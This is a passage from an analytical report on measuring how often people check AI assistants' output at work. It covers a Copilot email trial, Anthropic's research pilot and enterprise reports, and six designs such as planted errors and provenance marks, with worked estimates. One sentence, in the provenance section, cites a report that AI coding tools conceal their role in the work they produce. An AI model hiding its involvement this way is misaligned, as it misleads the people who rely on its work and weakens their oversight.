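This is much better evidence of a time saving than a survey answer or a model's estimate, because it comes from the software's records and has a comparison group. The records also include time spent after the assistant replies, which a chat log leaves out. If workers had spent longer correcting Copilot's drafts in their inboxes than the drafts saved them, time on email would have gone up.

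A fall in time spent on email could include a fall in checking. Suppose Copilot condenses a thread of 30 messages into one paragraph. One worker might read the paragraph, open the two messages that matter and confirm the delivery date before replying to the client, which takes three minutes instead of ten. Another might read only the paragraph and reply in one minute. The second worker saves more time but sends the client the wrong date if the summary is wrong. Average time on email doesn't show which of these workers is more typical. Random assignment can establish that Copilot caused the fall, but not whether people stopped checking.

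Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, so the provider had an interest in this result too. Random assignment limits how much that could influence the estimate of time saved, but the company still decided which activities its software recorded. The trial also tested an early version of Copilot that mostly summarised and drafted on request. An assistant that sends routine replies by itself could save far more email time, and some of those emails might go out without anyone reading them first.

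## Proposals for measuring checking directly

Office software can record when a worker sent an email, but not whether the worker read it first. To find out, somebody has to ask the worker, watch the work, or plant a mistake and see who catches it. So far Anthropic has mostly provided access to the records it already holds, both to a few outside researchers and to companies that want to study their own staff.

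### What outside researchers could ask

Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR took part in the pilot that Anthropic made public in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company already knew these groups and trusted them to cope with a rough first version.

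Each group wrote a fixed set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code. The researchers received totals and descriptions of clusters, but no conversations. Anthropic then published the same outputs, which come to 2,077 rows according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*.

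A researcher in the pilot could have asked whether the user disputed an answer or mentioned looking something up. That would help to estimate v, the visible part of checking, but not q, the share of the remaining answers that people check elsewhere. The Stanford team's questions came closest to this. Captain Compliance lists five things the team looked for users to do with an output: use it directly, read it to understand an issue, adapt it, critique it or reject it. It also notes that understanding an answer isn't the same as verifying it. Shao and colleagues found that users tried to recover in 78.7% of conversations that had run into friction, but a user who gave up on the chat and phoned an accountant would not have been counted as trying to recover.

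The pilot also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it missed many of the workplaces where a second person has to approve a document.

Even the visible part of checking would have been hard to measure well. The partners tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions for this reason. Anthropic also warns against citing Clio's published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, so a question about checking would need its own validation.

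A study of checking would have to follow up with the same people after the chat, and the pilot wasn't designed for that. Each study in the pilot drew a separate random sample, which is one reason Anthropic thinks nobody could combine the results to identify a user. The company says it would revisit that reasoning if it ever supported research that follows people over time. Annamalai and colleagues already dispute that the pilot's privacy audit was enough.

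### What employers can ask

Anthropic announced smart reports and surveys for Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, on October 28, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, an administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to cover, and can add custom questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts the work into types and assigns a cost to each type. The report also lists common obstacles, such as repeated rework, and counts the sessions that produced nothing usable.

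An employer could use a custom question to find out how often its staff dispute Claude's figures, which nobody outside the company can do. But the reports are built from transcripts, so they leave out any check made after the session.

The surveys could go further because users answer questions in them. The four default questions in Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* are about the user's most valuable recent work with Claude, the time it took, habits worth copying, and what would break if the team lost access. None is about whether anyone checked the output. The first includes how users could tell that the outcome was better than it would have been without Claude, and somebody might answer that they compared it with a source.

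Administrators can add a question about checking, but the survey is poorly suited to one. It appears after a reply in chat or between tasks in Cowork, when the user may not have done anything with the output yet. Exported results include each person's email address, so administrators can see which analysts admitted to forwarding a summary unread.

OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console* describes a similar survey with fixed questions about productivity, hours saved and quality. Customers can't add their own questions, but exports leave out names and email addresses unless the customer turns them on. A useful survey of checking would need both Anthropic's custom questions and OpenAI's default anonymity.

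### Six designs and where they come from

The table compares six ways to estimate q more closely. "Constructed" marks a design assembled for this report from existing methods, not taken from a published proposal.

| Design | Source or nearest precedent | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question about one answer | Constructed; Anthropic and OpenAI survey users about their work in general | Low | Moderate, because each reply belongs to a particular conversation |
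| Panel that records work across applications | Constructed; Liu, Zhou and colleagues logged 77 people in an experiment | High | High, because recordings pick up everything on the screen |
| Errors planted in real work | Constructed; Zheng and colleagues planted errors in an experiment | High, because someone has to remove every missed error | Moderate, because results can expose weak reviewers |
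| Provenance marks | Baumann and colleagues for code; constructed for office documents | Moderate | Moderate, because marks follow a person's drafts |
| Secure join to company records | OpenAI for employment data; constructed for records of review | Moderate to high | Moderate, because somebody has to match identities |
| Reporting duty | Constructed | Low for a large firm, but many firms would pay it | Low, if firms report only counts |

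### Asking about one answer

The cheapest design is to pick a random answer and ask its user about it later. People tend to answer a general question such as "Do you check AI output?" by describing their best habits, which is harder to do when the question is about a specific answer, such as yesterday's market summary. The choices could include comparing a figure with a source, running the code, asking a colleague, using the answer without doing any of these, and not using it at all. The last choice separates answers that people used without checking from those that didn't need checking because they were never used.

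The timing of the question also matters. Anthropic found that users tend to like potentially disempowering exchanges in the moment but rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on the outputs. Asking seconds after the answer would mostly measure first impressions, while asking a month later would rely on memory. A day or two is probably right for a market summary, though a contract may need longer.

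Suppose a provider asks about 1,000 answers that met no visible scrutiny and that people went on to use. Users say they checked 420 of them outside the chat. Then q is 42%, give or take three percentage points for sampling error. If v is 28.7%, the rate Biswas and Lin found in public chat collections, the total is:

0.287 + (0.713 × 0.42) = 0.586, or about 59%

Transcripts alone would have left the total anywhere from 28.7% to 100%. But the 59% assumes that people told the truth, and many will overstate their checking. Suppose a separate study finds that 90% of people who checked an answer say so, and that 20% of people who didn't check also claim they did. The correction for an imperfect classifier works here as well:

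q = (42 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = 31%

Total checking then falls to about 51%.

People who ignore the question are a bigger problem. If the provider had to ask about 4,000 answers to get those 1,000 replies, and we assume nothing about the other 3,000, q could be anywhere from 10.5% to 85.5%. Total checking would then be between 36% and 90%, even if everyone who replied was honest. Money would therefore be better spent on raising the response rate than on a bigger sample.

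The two rates also have to describe the same answers, so a real study would measure v and q on one sample instead of borrowing the 28.7%.

Anthropic already has part of what this design needs. It tells participants in its Anthropic Interviewer studies that it may combine their responses with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage. These summaries wouldn't show which of Claude's answers a participant was talking about, so Anthropic would need to link responses to specific answers and get consent to do so.

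### Recording work after the chat

Researchers could estimate the correction for overstatement from a panel of volunteers who let software record what they do in their browser, documents and email for a few weeks. They could see an analyst get a draft, open the trade association's report and change the 14%. They could also test whether visible scrutiny works as a proxy for total checking.

Most of the work is in reviewing the recordings. If 200 people each record 20 hours of work, one person would need about two years of full-time viewing to watch all 4,000 hours. Researchers could cut this sharply by watching only the period after each AI answer, or by using software to pick out moments when someone opens a source. If they use software, they would also need to measure its error rates.

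The recordings would still miss checks made on paper or in conversation, and a report open on screen doesn't prove that anyone read it. People who volunteer to have their screens recorded are also unlikely to be typical, and those with careless habits have the most reason to decline. A small panel is therefore a poor way to estimate checking across a whole company. It is better suited to testing how far people's answers to a follow-up question can be trusted, so using both designs would be more useful than using either alone.

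### Planting errors

Planting errors tests what reviewers catch. Software engineers have long used a version of this called error seeding, in which they add known bugs to a program and see how many the testers find.

Office staff would first agree to have deliberate mistakes put in a small share of their AI drafts over the next six months. For example, a program between the model and the user might change 11% to 14% in an analyst's draft and record the change. If the analyst corrects the figure, the program counts a catch. If she tries to email the draft without correcting it, the program restores the right figure before the email goes out. A company that can't guarantee this last step shouldn't run the test, and some work, such as medical advice, is too risky for it in any case.

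Suppose staff catch 120 of 200 planted errors. The detection rate is 60%, give or take seven points. That margin treats the 200 errors as independent, but they won't be, because some people check more carefully than others. If 20 people received ten errors each, and each person's results were moderately correlated (0.2), the margin would be about 11 points.

The 60% figure measures the share of errors staff caught, not how much they checked. Staff could have checked every draft and caught 60% of the errors, or checked three-quarters of the drafts and caught 80% of the errors in those. In the first case, the company needs better reviewers or better tools. In the second, it needs staff to check more often. Recordings or follow-up questions could show which case applies.

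An employer may care more about detection than effort, because undetected errors reach the client. The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same staff found 90 real errors in the same drafts, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the drafts contained about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6) and staff missed about 60. The second condition is hard to meet, because an error that is easy to plant, such as a changed number, is probably easier to spot than some real model errors, such as a plausible argument that leaves out an important fact.

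### Following text into documents and company records

A provenance mark is a tag or hidden pattern that identifies text as written by a model. Baumann and colleagues tagged the lines that coding agents wrote and traced them into commits. Office software could do the same with a paragraph pasted from a model and record how much of it the user changed before sending it.

An edit is decent evidence that someone read at least part of the text, but people may also read a text carefully and leave it unchanged. The time between an answer appearing and the user sending it to someone may be more useful. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word summary takes 96 seconds to read, so someone who emails it after 15 seconds can't have read it all at that speed. Transcripts alone can't rule out that people check nearly every answer, but if timing data showed that a tenth of answers were sent too quickly to be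 read in full, at most 90% could have been fully read before they were sent.

Marks are easy to lose, since a user can retype or paraphrase a passage. The tools may also hide their part in the work. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code Anthropic accidentally leaked on March 31, 2026, about 512,000 lines, revealed how AI tools are concealing their role in what they help produce. A measure built on marks would then undercount AI work, perhaps most where people would rather not disclose it.

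A secure join works without marks. Two organisations put their records into a controlled system, which matches people by a scrambled identifier, runs approved queries and releases only totals. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use joined usage to employment data in this way, and Anthropic (2026) has linked survey answers to usage through its own system, but neither join included records of people reviewing the output.

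To study checking, a provider and a law firm could match the times of Claude sessions to the firm's document history. They might find that lawyers approved AI-drafted contracts after a median of 12 minutes, compared with 40 for other contracts. That would justify a closer look at the AI-drafted contracts, but it wouldn't prove carelessness, since those contracts might be simpler. Studies like this would also over-represent firms that keep good records, which may well be the ones that check most. Agreeing on the legal terms could easily cost more than the analysis.

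### Making companies report

All of these designs depend on companies volunteering, and a company that suspects its staff check very little has a reason not to. A legal duty to take part would include those companies.

Developers could be required to publish the rate of visible scrutiny for each product, along with the error counts needed to correct that rate. Companies that use AI for consequential work could be required to randomly sample their outputs each year and report how many somebody checked, and how. In menow.fr's *Claude veut montrer aux entreprises ce que leur budget IA produit réellement*, Eric Thomas similarly suggests that companies ask themselves whether the document or code passed review and how much human work it took to verify and correct it.

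The main danger is that companies would comply just by adding a "reviewed" button. If staff must click it before they send anything, the reported rate will be 100%, however little they check. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted have the same weakness. Requiring companies to also report a detection rate from planted errors would make the figures harder to inflate, but much more expensive to produce. I'd limit that requirement to large companies and high-stakes uses.

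### The main objections

Workers have good reason to distrust software that watches them. Fortune (2026) reports that nine workplace monitoring apps shared identifying data about workers, including names and emails, with outside companies. A third of the apps could track a worker's precise location even outside working hours. Smart reports have drawn the same complaint, although they hide names by default and log each time a viewer reveals them. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* questions whether the anonymity will hold in practice. Anthropic says the reports "aren’t for evaluating individual performance", as quoted in Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?*, but a manager who has seen a name may still remember it when evaluating that worker.

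The best reply is to keep individual data from the employer. An outside research group would hold the recordings and give the company only totals for large groups, without revealing who had agreed to take part. This works fairly well for panels and follow-up questions but less well for planted errors, because the company's own systems have to deliver them, and in a team of six even a total can identify someone.

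People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Researchers can reduce this effect by running long studies, so that the novelty wears off, and by planting errors so rarely that people stop looking for them. Being observed probably makes people check more, so the observed rate is likely an upper bound on their usual rate. If a panel checked 45% of its answers, that would be evidence that similar people normally check a smaller share.

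Most of these measures need only counts, so companies wouldn't have to share their secret contracts or source code. Companies will also object to clients learning that reviewers missed 40% of planted errors. Anthropic already treats linking an identifiable organisation to its non-public activity as a harm that its released research data must prevent. A regulator could collect each company's error rate in confidence and publish only industry-wide figures. Outsiders couldn't then verify any single company's number, so the regulator would need the right to inspect the records behind it.

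The last objection is that providers would be evaluating themselves. Anthropic's pilot partly addresses this. The contracts limited the company's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. But Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the runs, operated the system and made the final decision on what data to share. In each study, it redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed and gave the researchers brief reasons.

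Providers sometimes publish findings that don't flatter them. Anthropic, to its credit, has reported that some of its own staff worry about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output. But a company that chooses what to measure can avoid an awkward result by never asking the question. For a study of checking, an outside group should write the questions, draw the sample and label a random part of it by hand, inside the provider's systems if privacy requires it. The pilot's rule that no outsider sees a conversation would need an exception for users who had agreed to it.
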